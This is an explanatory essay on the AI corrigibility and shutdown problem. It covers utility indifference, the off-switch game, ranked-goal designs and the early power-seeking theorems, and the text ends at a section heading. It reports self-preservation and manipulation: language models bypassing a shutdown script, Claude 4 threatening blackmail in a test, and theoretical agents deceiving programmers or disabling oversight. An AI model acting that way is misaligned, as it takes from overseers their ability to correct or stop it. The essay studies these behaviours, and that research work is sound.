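If a dam program faithfully passes on a bad goal, its operators need to be able to correct it. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for a utility function that would make an expected utility maximiser behave this way. They studied a shutdown button as a toy model of correction in general, not as a design for real machines. None of the functions they tried met all their requirements.

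Soares and colleagues did not find penalising bad behaviour promising. An agent with a penalty for deception may still gain from changing its programmers' beliefs, so it has a reason to search for a method that the penalty's definition of deception misses. They compared this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. They wanted an agent with no reason to search for such a method, and they doubted that uncertainty about human wishes would be enough to produce one.

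### The model and its requirements

The model has three steps:

1. The agent takes an action, a₁.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, that reveals which.
3. The agent takes a second action, a₂.

The programmers start with two utility functions. U_N covers normal operation and is a first attempt that they do not fully trust. U_S rewards safe shutdown. They have to combine the two into a single function U(a₁, o, a₂) that meets five desiderata:

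1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down after a press.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build successors and sub-agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it makes the agent maximise U_N.

Thorstad leaves the third requirement out of a revised version of the problem, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down.

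The agent in the model knows how likely each observation is after each action, and it always picks the best action. Its utility function cannot change. The model represents the programmers only as a probability of pressing the button. It also assumes that somebody has already written U_S, which Soares and colleagues single out as unrealistic. For example, if the agent is putting up a building when the order to stop arrives, freezing its cranes at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling everything it has started could keep parts of the agent running for days.

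### Why a fixed reward fails

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and pays a fixed reward, c, for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose an honest first action is worth 10 if the button stays unpressed, and leaves a 50 per cent chance of a press. The agent could instead deceive its programmers. This takes some effort, so the unpressed value falls to 9, but the chance of a press falls to 10 per cent. The expected utilities are

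honest: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c

deceptive: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c

and deception wins whenever c is below 7.75.

A high reward causes the opposite problem. Suppose the agent can also alarm its programmers, which again lowers the value of leaving the button unpressed to 9 but raises the chance that they press it to 90 per cent. Alarming them has an expected utility of 0.9 + 0.9c, which is higher than that of honesty when c is above 10.25.

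| Shutdown reward | Honest | Deceive | Alarm | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | Deceive |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Honest |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Alarm |

Soares and colleagues proved more generally that for any costly action that makes a press less likely, a low enough reward makes the agent prefer that action to the honest one. A high enough reward has the same effect for any costly action that makes a press more likely. An agent that wants its button pressed but cannot reach it might deliberately cause harm until its programmers press it.

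A reward of 10 works in the table because it equals the highest value the agent can get without a press. But the range of rewards that work narrows as manipulation lowers that value by less. If deceiving or alarming the programmers lowers it only to 9.99, the reward has to lie between 9.9775 and 10.0025. The right reward also changes while the agent is running. If the agent wins the lottery, it can achieve much more by staying on, and the old reward is then too low.

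Very little of this depends on the button, and *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* derives the same results for a gambler in a casino. Anyone who maximises expected value, and whose winnings depend on some event, will pay to make the better outcome more likely if the price is low enough. This incentive disappears only when both outcomes are worth the same.

### Making the agent indifferent

Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong introduced, keeps the two outcomes equal by adjusting the shutdown reward to whatever the agent has done. In the three-step model, it defines

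U = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button

U = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does

with the correction term

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁]

where E[…] is the expected value under the stated conditions. The first part pays the agent what it would expect to get without a press. The second part takes away what it expects to get from shutting down.

Suppose safe shutdown is worth 3 under U_S. The correction f(a₁) is 7 after the honest action and 6 after the deceptive one, so total utility after a press is 10 or 9, respectively, the same as without a press. Honesty now has an expected utility of 10 and deception 9, however likely a press is. The agent still shuts down when the button is pressed, because its third-step action cannot change f(a₁) and shutting down maximizes U_S.

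Before the programmers decide, this agent behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button. This removes its reason to spend resources on deception, but also causes two failures.

### Unstoppable machinery and bad news

Suppose the agent is about to write the software for the heavy machinery on its building site. Software that halts the machines on command takes slightly longer to write, which lowers the value from 10 to 9.99 if the button is not pressed. If the button is pressed, U_S gives 0 if everything halts safely and −1,000 if the machines keep running.

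With the stoppable machines, the correction is 9.99, and the agent gets 9.99 whether or not the button is pressed. With the unstoppable machines, the correction is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010. A press then brings −1,000 + 1,010 = 10, so the correction cancels the whole penalty. The agent gets 10 either way and chooses the unstoppable machines. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will not accept any loss, however small, to keep its successors or sub-agents stoppable, however low the result scores under U_S. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives the example of an AI that coordinates drones around the world and will not give up anything in advance to make sure that they can land safely after a press.

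This failure is hard to repair because the fourth and fifth desiderata conflict. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser until the button is pressed cannot also spend resources on something that U_N does not value. Nobody has said how much it should spend, and letting it spend whatever it takes is a bad answer, since it might use up its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure, but gives the agent a reason to act as if it had false beliefs and to take bad gambles.

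The other failure arises when the agent learns something besides whether anyone has pressed the button. Suppose that U_N will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and that the programmers' decision has nothing to do with the coin. If the agent simply watches the toss, its expected utility is

E[U_N | no press] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

It could instead build a small mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so

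E[U_N | no press] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent gets 10 from the coin on heads and 10 in compensation on tails, so it builds the arm. It acts as if committing to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. With a suitable arm, it would also value a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 at 1,000.

This can be dangerous, although it looks harmless in the coin example. An agent that cannot reach its button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its results are worse than it expected, so that people shut it down in exactly those cases. If its programmers would shut it down after an event that U_N rates highly, it also has a reason to change the programmers.

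Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might fix this. The agent would calculate what it would have received in the present case if nobody had pressed the button, instead of averaging over the cases in which nobody presses it. After tails, that amount is 0, so the agent would gain nothing from the arm.

### Holtman's car factory

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) makes a repair along these lines. Its agent receives a reward at every time step, and the correction term is the value of continuing under the old rewards minus the value of continuing under the new ones. The agent calculates both from the actual state of the world when the button is pressed, so bad news that has already arrived lowers the compensation too. Compensation fixed in advance would not adjust this way. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates the problem with a casino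 example, in which a box holds $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and pressing a button swaps the box for one holding $50. The gambler is indifferent until the coin is visible, and then wants to press the button after tails and prevent a press after heads.

Holtman developed the proofs alongside a simulator. In its toy world, an agent runs a car factory for 25 steps and can build ten cars per step. A petrol car earns 2 until the people press a button, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. The people will press the button after the sixth step, but the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare resources to lobby for a delay. Lobbying reduces its earnings by 2, while each extra step of petrol production earns it 10 more than building electric cars would. The agent plans perfectly because it predicts the future by running a copy of the simulated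 world.

Without a correction term, the agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and with enough influence it kept the people from ever pressing the button. Adjusting the rewards by hand stopped the lobbying only when an electric car earned exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. With the correction term, it built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones, however much influence it had.

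In the simulator, the indifferent agent also failed to prepare for the button press. In one run, the factory was going to lose its ability to build electric cars, and the agent could prevent this early on by giving up one car. It did not, because it planned as if petrol production would never end. After the press, it built electric cars for three steps and then sat idle. In another run, it spent the last step before the press improving a petrol line it would never use.

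Holtman therefore added a large penalty for reaching any state in which an agent with the rewards that apply after the button press could achieve almost nothing. The agent then gave up some reward to protect its equipment. The requirement that the agent maintain the sensors and tools it will need for shutdown became a sixth desideratum.

According to Holtman, the 2015 model had trouble with successors partly because it put the utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it and the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman's agent stores its reward function inside the world, so it usually has a reason to give its successors an equivalent one, including the part about the button. This also exposes the reward function to attack. Holtman imagined a cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars for deleting its correction term. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. A penalty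 of 10,000 for changing the reward function raised the number needed to about 5,000, but an agent with such a penalty might devote its factory to protecting itself from meteorites, or hand over cars to a blackmailer whose threats were hardly credible.

Holtman's proof therefore covers only worlds in which the agent can keep its reward function intact and does so. It also assumes that the rest of the world doesn't react to which reward function the agent's processor contains, and that pressing or disabling the button leaves the agent worse off in some way. If the agent can get useful spare parts by taking the button apart, the correction term gives it no reason to leave the button alone.

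The fourth desideratum remains the weakest part. With the added penalty, the agent builds a second petrol line that it can stop. But the rewards after the button press count only finished cars, so the agent has no such reason to ensure that a sub-agent building petrol engines can be stopped. Holtman assumes that advanced agents will want to keep control of their sub-agents anyway, because their own plans may change. That assumption is plausible, but the desideratum was supposed to guarantee this behaviour. Holtman later found an agent that provably satisfies all six desiderata but is still less corrigible than one would like.

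### From a proof to a factory

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, replaced the button with an input terminal through which people can repeatedly update the agent's goals, and asked what it would take to build such an agent. A mathematical proof holds only inside its model. Designers can make the model more realistic, for instance by having the agent learn how the world works instead of knowing it from the start. They can also make the real system fit the model more closely, as bridge builders do when they keep the calculated load on a steel beam below a third of its strength.

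The largest remaining gap concerns the computer that runs the agent. The model treats it as a mathematical object that nothing can break, but a real computer can lose power, and the agent could send a robot to tamper with it. Holtman sketched a factory with the computer in a separate building, surrounded by five metres of empty space and sensors that detect intruders. Setting off the sensors gives the agent a penalty larger than the reward it could gain by feeding itself false production figures. The designers also cap the reward for production to keep the penalty at a reasonable size.

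This defence works only if the agent correctly predicts that it will set off the sensors. Suppose it has never seen a robot with pink polka dots enter the building, and its learning system wrongly estimates a 0.027 per cent chance per time step that such a robot will trigger the penalty. The agent then paints a robot, sends it in and corrupts the software that the proof was about, even though the theorem about indifference is still true.

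Holtman did not think science alone could settle how much protection is enough. Bridge builders rely on a safety culture, a shared set of rules for choosing margins when nobody can calculate the risk exactly. The feedback between a learning agent of this kind and the people around it may be harder to predict than the oscillations of a bridge.

### Giving up complete preferences

Elliott Thornley instead asked which assumptions about an agent's preferences make it interfere with its button, and whether designers could drop one of them. Thornley's first theorem, about agents that prevent a press, also shows that an agent will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. An agent that rarely had a preference either way could still be safe, but a second theorem shows why a useful agent is unlikely to be like this.

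The second theorem assumes that preferences are complete, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose the agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, and that it prefers more facts when the runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 4 in a long one, it must prefer 5 in a long run to 3 in a short one. Each of the 6 short runs can therefore tie with at most one long run, so there are at most 6 ties. The agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs, and each of these preferences could give it a reason to interfere with the button.

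A third theorem shows that patience makes this problem worse, because agents that accept larger sacrifices for their long-term goals will also give up more to control the button. A useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow. If it also doesn't care whether a shutdown comes straight after today's work or after an idle day, it must be willing to give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow, when staying on would let it find the 101.

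Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering with the button, but doubted that anyone could tell whether the dislike was general enough. An agent that had learned not to block the button might still build a decoy, mislead the people who use it or ask another machine to help. Soares and colleagues raised a similar objection to penalties.

Thornley proposed giving up completeness instead. An agent with incomplete preferences can prefer 5 facts to 4 when the runs are the same length, but have no preference between a short run and a long one. Unlike indifference, this lack of preference remains after small changes, such as adding a fact to the long run, because the agent does not compare the two runs. The first theorem then no longer implies that the agent has a reason to prevent or cause a press.

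Cullen and colleagues put this into practice by training gridworld agents to be neutral about the length of a game. Thorstad gives the example of a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A fully neutral agent still delays its shutdown by pressing the button in half of all games, although it has no preference for the longer game that would lead it to give something up for the delay.

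Thorstad also questions how such an agent reasons, because it does as well as possible for each length its life might have but ignores how its own actions affect that length. Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay tax because, jailed or not, one would rather have kept the money. This is a serious flaw when the agent pursues an ordinary goal, but it is what the designers intended for shutdown, so they have to decide how much lost performance to accept.

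### Nayebi's ranked goals

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which appeared in 2025 and was part of a workshop in January 2026, Nayebi gives the agent five utility functions instead of two. They are, from most to least important:

1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
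3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for actions that change what other goals could still achieve.
5. The task itself.

The agent adds the five scores, with weights large enough that a lower goal can never outweigh a higher one. Suppose the task score ranges from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1, and the mildest side effect scores −0.5 on low impact. Weights of 41 for low impact, 42 for truthfulness, 43 for switch access and 73 for deference then meet Nayebi's conditions. Acting without permission changes the deference score from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 146. The agent could gain at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 from truthfulness, low impact and the task, so it waits.

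Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always waits, never interferes with the switch, tells the truth and leaves no lasting side effects. This holds even if the human is irrational or knows less than the agent. Nayebi also proves that no single stream of reward can satisfy all five of the 2015 desiderata in every environment of a type where the agent can tamper with its reward and some catastrophes earn it a positive reward. Nayebi's agent also maximises a single weighted sum. The important difference is that its utility function directly includes waiting for approval, whereas Soares and colleagues hoped to get obedience by combining the task with a function for shutdown.

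This moves much of the difficulty into the definitions, because somebody has to specify, in terms a machine can measure, what counts as a true statement, a side effect and doing nothing. The fourth desideratum holds because, in the model, creating a sub-agent copies the five utilities into it. If an attacker might have rewritten an agent's values, no general procedure can decide whether the agent will ever misbehave, though an auditor can efficiently check a limited number of steps.

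The theorem for many rounds is much weaker than the single-round theorem. It allows for errors in the learned utilities and in planning, and its bound on the probability of failure grows in proportion to those errors. But it requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task score, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much each round counts relative to the one before. The smallest margin is always below the weight on low impact, and M is always more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. With γ at 0.1, the bound for ten rounds multiplies the errors by about 1.1 billion, so it is useful only if they are less than roughly a billionth of the safety margins.

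A commenter on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's plain-language summary, objected that strict rankings fail under uncertainty, because an agent that is never quite certain about its top priority will keep working on it and never reach the rest. Nayebi replied that the four safety goals test only the next step, and that the agent passes the first simply by waiting. The commenter accepted this for the formal model, but thought the hard part would be getting a real AI to treat the goals so short-sightedly. Nayebi describes the framework as a guide to what developers should try to measure, not a ready solution for current language models.

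### Language models told to shut down

Researchers can now run a rough version of the shutdown scenario on real systems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) bypassed the script and carried on in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

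An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction cut its rate to 2 per cent.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same set-up. It was mistakenly trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and it stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first. Palisade's researchers also think that the models were mostly trying to complete the task. In the follow-up work that Thorstad describes, resistance also disappeared when the researchers told three leading models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, although a model that wanted to survive should have resisted more.

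The three-step model predicts the basic pattern. An agent with a task, an easy way round the button and no reward for shutting down will avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct. Telling an AI model to comply works like raising the shutdown reward, and it has the expected effect. But the three-step model does not predict how often systems resist. An expected utility maximiser with fixed beliefs and a strict preference would resist every time or never, and the theory does not explain why the same instruction worked on GPT-5 and mostly failed on Grok 4. All these systems date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

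Language models have also tried manipulation, the behaviour that most worried Soares and colleagues. In one test, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 pm. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The three-step model does not cover some later results. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California experiments in which AI models acted to preserve other AI models, and did so more often when they knew that the others existed. The researchers suggested that the AI models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, perhaps learned from human writing. Because the three-step model has only one agent and one button, it cannot produce this behaviour unless the modeller adds the other machine's survival to U_N.

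## The off-switch game and its rational human

Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about human wishes would be enough to make a machine accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a model in which such uncertainty is enough. A button press in this game is evidence that the robot was about to do something harmful, not just an event with a certain probability, as it was in the three-step model.

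The game has one human, one robot and one possible action, such as booking a hotel. The action is worth U to the human. The robot's only aim is to get the human as much utility as possible, but it does not know U and has only a prior over its possible values. It moves first and has three options:

- Act: it carries out the action at once, bypassing or disabling its off switch. The result is worth U.
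- Switch itself off: the result is worth 0.
- Wait: it proposes the action and lets the human decide. The result is worth U if the human allows the action and 0 if the human presses the switch.

### Why waiting is never worse

A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is zero or more and presses the switch otherwise. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and the robot has to compare

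waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

the better of acting and switching off: max(E[U], 0)

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, so waiting is never worse. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U might be positive and might be negative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops every harmful action. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting yields 9 and waiting yields 9.5, so it still waits, but the advantage is only 0.5. If it is completely sure that the action is good, both options yield 10.

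The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone only because the human's decision to press it depends on U, so a press gives the robot information about U. If the switch instead turned the robot off at random half the time, waiting in the original example would yield 1 on average, while acting immediately would yield 2.

The theorem also relies on several simplifying assumptions:

- The human is rational and never gives the wrong answer.
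- The robot has the right prior over what the human wants.
- Asking costs nothing.
- The human knows everything relevant that the robot knows.

### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability q. In the original example, waiting now yields

0.6 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.4 × q × 10 = 6 − 10q

which falls to 2 when q is 0.4. If the human errs more often than that, the robot should act without asking.

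When the possible gain and loss are the same size, a robot that thinks the action is probably good defers as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95 per cent sure therefore stops deferring once q, the human's error rate, passes 0.05. With a larger possible loss, the robot defers at higher error rates. If the possible loss rises from 10 to 100 while the gain stays at 10, the same robot defers at error rates of up to 34 per cent.

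Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch. They model adults as erring mostly when little is at stake. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's worth to the human and β measures irrationality. If β is 5, the human allows an action worth 10 about 88 per cent of the time and an action worth 1 about 55 per cent of the time.

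Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when a robot should defer to such a person. If its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With β at 5 and σ at 10, the robot waits if it expects the action to be worth between −10 and 10. If σ falls to 5, it waits only if that value is between −2.5 and 2.5. Halving the robot's uncertainty thus cuts the range to a quarter of its width, and a robot that expects a value of 8 no longer waits.

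An assistant may do better by acting without asking a human, even when the human is very reliable. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an assistant called Rob deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, while asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice answers accurately. If her answer has more than about a 1.2 per cent chance of being misleading, Rob does better by booking without asking. This threshold is low, given that people mishear questions, lie about what they want and deceive themselves.

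Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem to a standard result that free information never makes a rational decision-maker's prospects worse. Neth points out that deferring to Alice is different from learning from her. If her answers are misleading 2 per cent of the time, Rob loses nothing by listening to her and then deciding for itself, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. The standard result also assumes that Rob maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable, and some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes can favour avoiding information.

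In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's utilities from messages. If the human is only partly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper concludes that designers should avoid machine-learning models that do not account for uncertainty. But Rob is uncertain too, and uncertainty alone does not guarantee that a robot will leave its switch alone.

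### Wrong priors and faulty code

With a perfectly rational human, a robot can have quite a bad prior without doing any harm. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that the action in the original example is good, when the right figure is 60 per cent. It still waits, and the human still gets 6 on average. A 5 per cent human error rate also does little damage by itself, since a robot with the right prior would wait and the human would get 5.5. But an overconfident robot that accounts for the human's errors acts without asking, and the human gets only 2. Together, the two failures lower the human's average payoff by 4, while the errors alone lower it by 0.5 and the bad prior alone does not lower it at all.

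In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined robots with errors in their code. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a human wants while trying to help. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates the value of the risky action as 2 or 54.

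The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5 per cent of all cases the human loses 50 as a result, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The other cases cannot make up for this, because no outcome is worth more than 2. Adding a shutdown command that the robot is free to ignore does not help. The command can only convince the faulty robot that the action is worth 2 rather than 54, or 54 rather than 2, and it rates both values above that of shutting down.

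If the designers instead force the robot to obey the command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. This yields 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome by a route where the command does not work, it does so, and the average becomes negative again. The remedies tried in the three-step model also fail here. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down as well, and utility indifference fails if the route around the command brings even a tiny benefit.

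Carey also found a gap in an earlier safeguard, under which a robot obeys every order for a trial period and keeps obeying if it has predicted the orders badly. If the robot's model treats shutting down and carrying on as the same action, it will predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the trial and then carry on whenever it should shut down.

People need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong. This weakens one possible defense of the off-switch game, that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. Carey therefore recommended a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove the module even if the system's prior or reward function is wrong.

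### The cost of asking

Asking takes up people's time. If that time counts as a loss of 1, the robot in the original example should still ask, because it gains 4 by waiting for an answer. A robot that is 95 per cent sure gains only 0.5, so it should act without asking.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* considers the case where the game also lasts for many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds, action A is worth −1 and action B is worth 1. The robot proposes A, and the human tells it to shut down. In a single-round game the robot would obey, but here it ignores the instruction because it can skip a turn, propose B and earn up to 99 over the remaining rounds. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this problem, because the human can use it to ask for a different action. A command to shut down then means that no available action is worth taking.

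People also make more mistakes in longer games because the robot's proposals are harder to judge. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but then the burden of the questions grows with the number of steps. Few people would want a household robot that asked permission to pick up each mug. The essay suggests that a robot that asks only when it is really unsure may be more useful, and safe enough. In its examples, robots that disobey a shutdown command mostly pause or look for another option. They are unlikely to do what the human has just rejected, but this is reassuring only if the robot's uncertainty is accurate.

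### A robot that knows something the human does not

Powerful AI systems may have far more information than the people who oversee them. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) showed that this gap in information can give a robot a reason to avoid oversight even when the human is perfectly rational, the robot can ask without penalty, and both want the same thing.

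In their example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. Another program has written code for the job. The code works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| Operating system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
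|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the human refuses, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so the human agrees. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Under the best policy, the assistant runs the code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for version 2.0. The human can therefore infer from the question that the code is for version 2.0, and agrees only when running version 2.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

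In a more general form of the original theorem, the assistant loses nothing by waiting if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, even if neither of them knows the full situation. The same is true if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed. But partial improvements in knowledge or communication can reduce the human's control. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the human knows only the first digit of the version number. When the human knows the full number, the best policy is to run one of the two types of code without asking. This improves the average result from 1 to 4/3 but leaves the human with less control. Letting the assistant send one more kind of message can also make it ask much less often.

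One could object that none of this is a safety problem, because the assistant avoids oversight only when that helps the human. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoffs in a model may not capture everything people care about. A person might accept a lower average payoff in return for approving every program that runs on their computer. The paper leaves open how often cases like the ones it describes arise in practice.

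Adding a second robot to the original game can also undermine deference. Agrawal and colleagues proved that if the values of two robots' actions simply add up, robots that would each defer alone also defer together, but that this can fail when the actions interact. Suppose that each of two robots faces the original gamble and the human errs 30 per cent of the time. Alone, each robot gets 3 by waiting and 2 by acting, so it waits. Suppose also that there is a bonus of 20 if both robots act. If one robot expects the other to act, it gains at least 10 by acting rather than doing nothing, and asking only creates a 30 per cent chance that the human will wrongly stop it. It is then a stable outcome for both robots to act without permission.

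### Uncertainty as a design principle

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original paper, sees the off-switch game as support for a different way of building AI. In *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), he argues that giving machines fixed objectives is a mistake because nobody can specify human objectives completely and correctly. Machines should instead pursue whatever people want while remaining uncertain about what that is. Such machines would learn from human choices, requests and commands, and would generally let people switch them off.

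Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

The robot also has to interpret human behaviour well. Suppose it thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that someone likes tea and coffee equally, and a 5 per cent chance that they drink only tea. If they make tea, the probability that they drink only tea rises to just 10 per cent, because a person with no preference would make tea half the time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this as a ceiling on inference and links it to incorrigibility. The ceiling appears when every best action under one goal is also a best action under another. The paper studies an alternative in which people choose actions partly to teach the robot, and the robot takes this into account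 when interpreting them.

MIRI's main objection to Russell's principle is that deference disappears once the robot has learned enough. If the human errs 10 per cent of the time, the robot in the original example defers to the human until it is 90 per cent sure that the action is good. Two pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the action is good, raise its confidence from 60 to 93 per cent, and it then acts regardless of what the human would have said. This is better for the human if the robot's confidence is accurate, but if the confidence comes from a bad prior, the off switch fails when people need it.

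A robot that expects to learn more may disable its off switch even before it is confident, find out for itself what the action is worth, and then decide. In the example, this yields 6, compared with 5 for deferring to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had recognised this limitation of their model, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information.

Russell and Yudkowsky debated the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the robot would ask permission unless it was sure observing was harmless. He also argued that a robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out the right one. If the goal it learned was only 0.1 per cent worse than the true one, people would probably still do far better than on their own.

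Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops asking when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected any learning rule people currently know how to write to settle on goals far from what they value. Even a machine built with a perfect rule would not let people switch it off, although nobody would need to.

The blog's author thought the disagreement depended on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody could correct. Carey's sign error shows that this is possible in principle, but not how likely it is. Russell's point about asking permission to observe also assumes that the human is rational, because a robot that expects the human to err can do better by investigating first. Uncertainty about goals is still better than a fixed goal, but it cannot replace an off switch that works when the robot is confidently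 wrong.

Neth sees a general dilemma between strong assumptions, which allow interesting proofs about machines that may never exist, and weaker ones, which cover more machines but let us prove little about them. Nayebi's ranked goals, by contrast, do not depend on the robot being uncertain.

The game also assumes that designers can give a robot a prior over human wishes, but the blog pointed out that deep learning has no obvious place to put one. Russell objected that this was true only of systems based on deep learning, and predicted in *If We Succeed* that AI would move back towards explicit logic and probability within a decade. So far it has not, and the designers of the leading systems still do not write down a prior.

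## Power-seeking theorems with random goals and perfect planning

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which does not know what people want, the machine in the power-seeking theorems knows its goal exactly. The people trying to predict its behaviour know nothing about that goal.

Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with almost any goal would try to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals, of which survival is the standard example, help with so many final goals in so many situations that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

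Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Some things, such as resources, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue them.
3. These agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of arrest, because fairness and other people's welfare also matter. An argument for catastrophe requires the third claim, but the theorems mostly concern the first.

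In 2016, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved an early theorem of this kind, about an agent that allocates resources among separate regions of its world. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) objects that a result about a model with such specific rules offers little support for a claim about a wide range of situations. Most later work builds on a more general theorem.

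### Power as average attainable value

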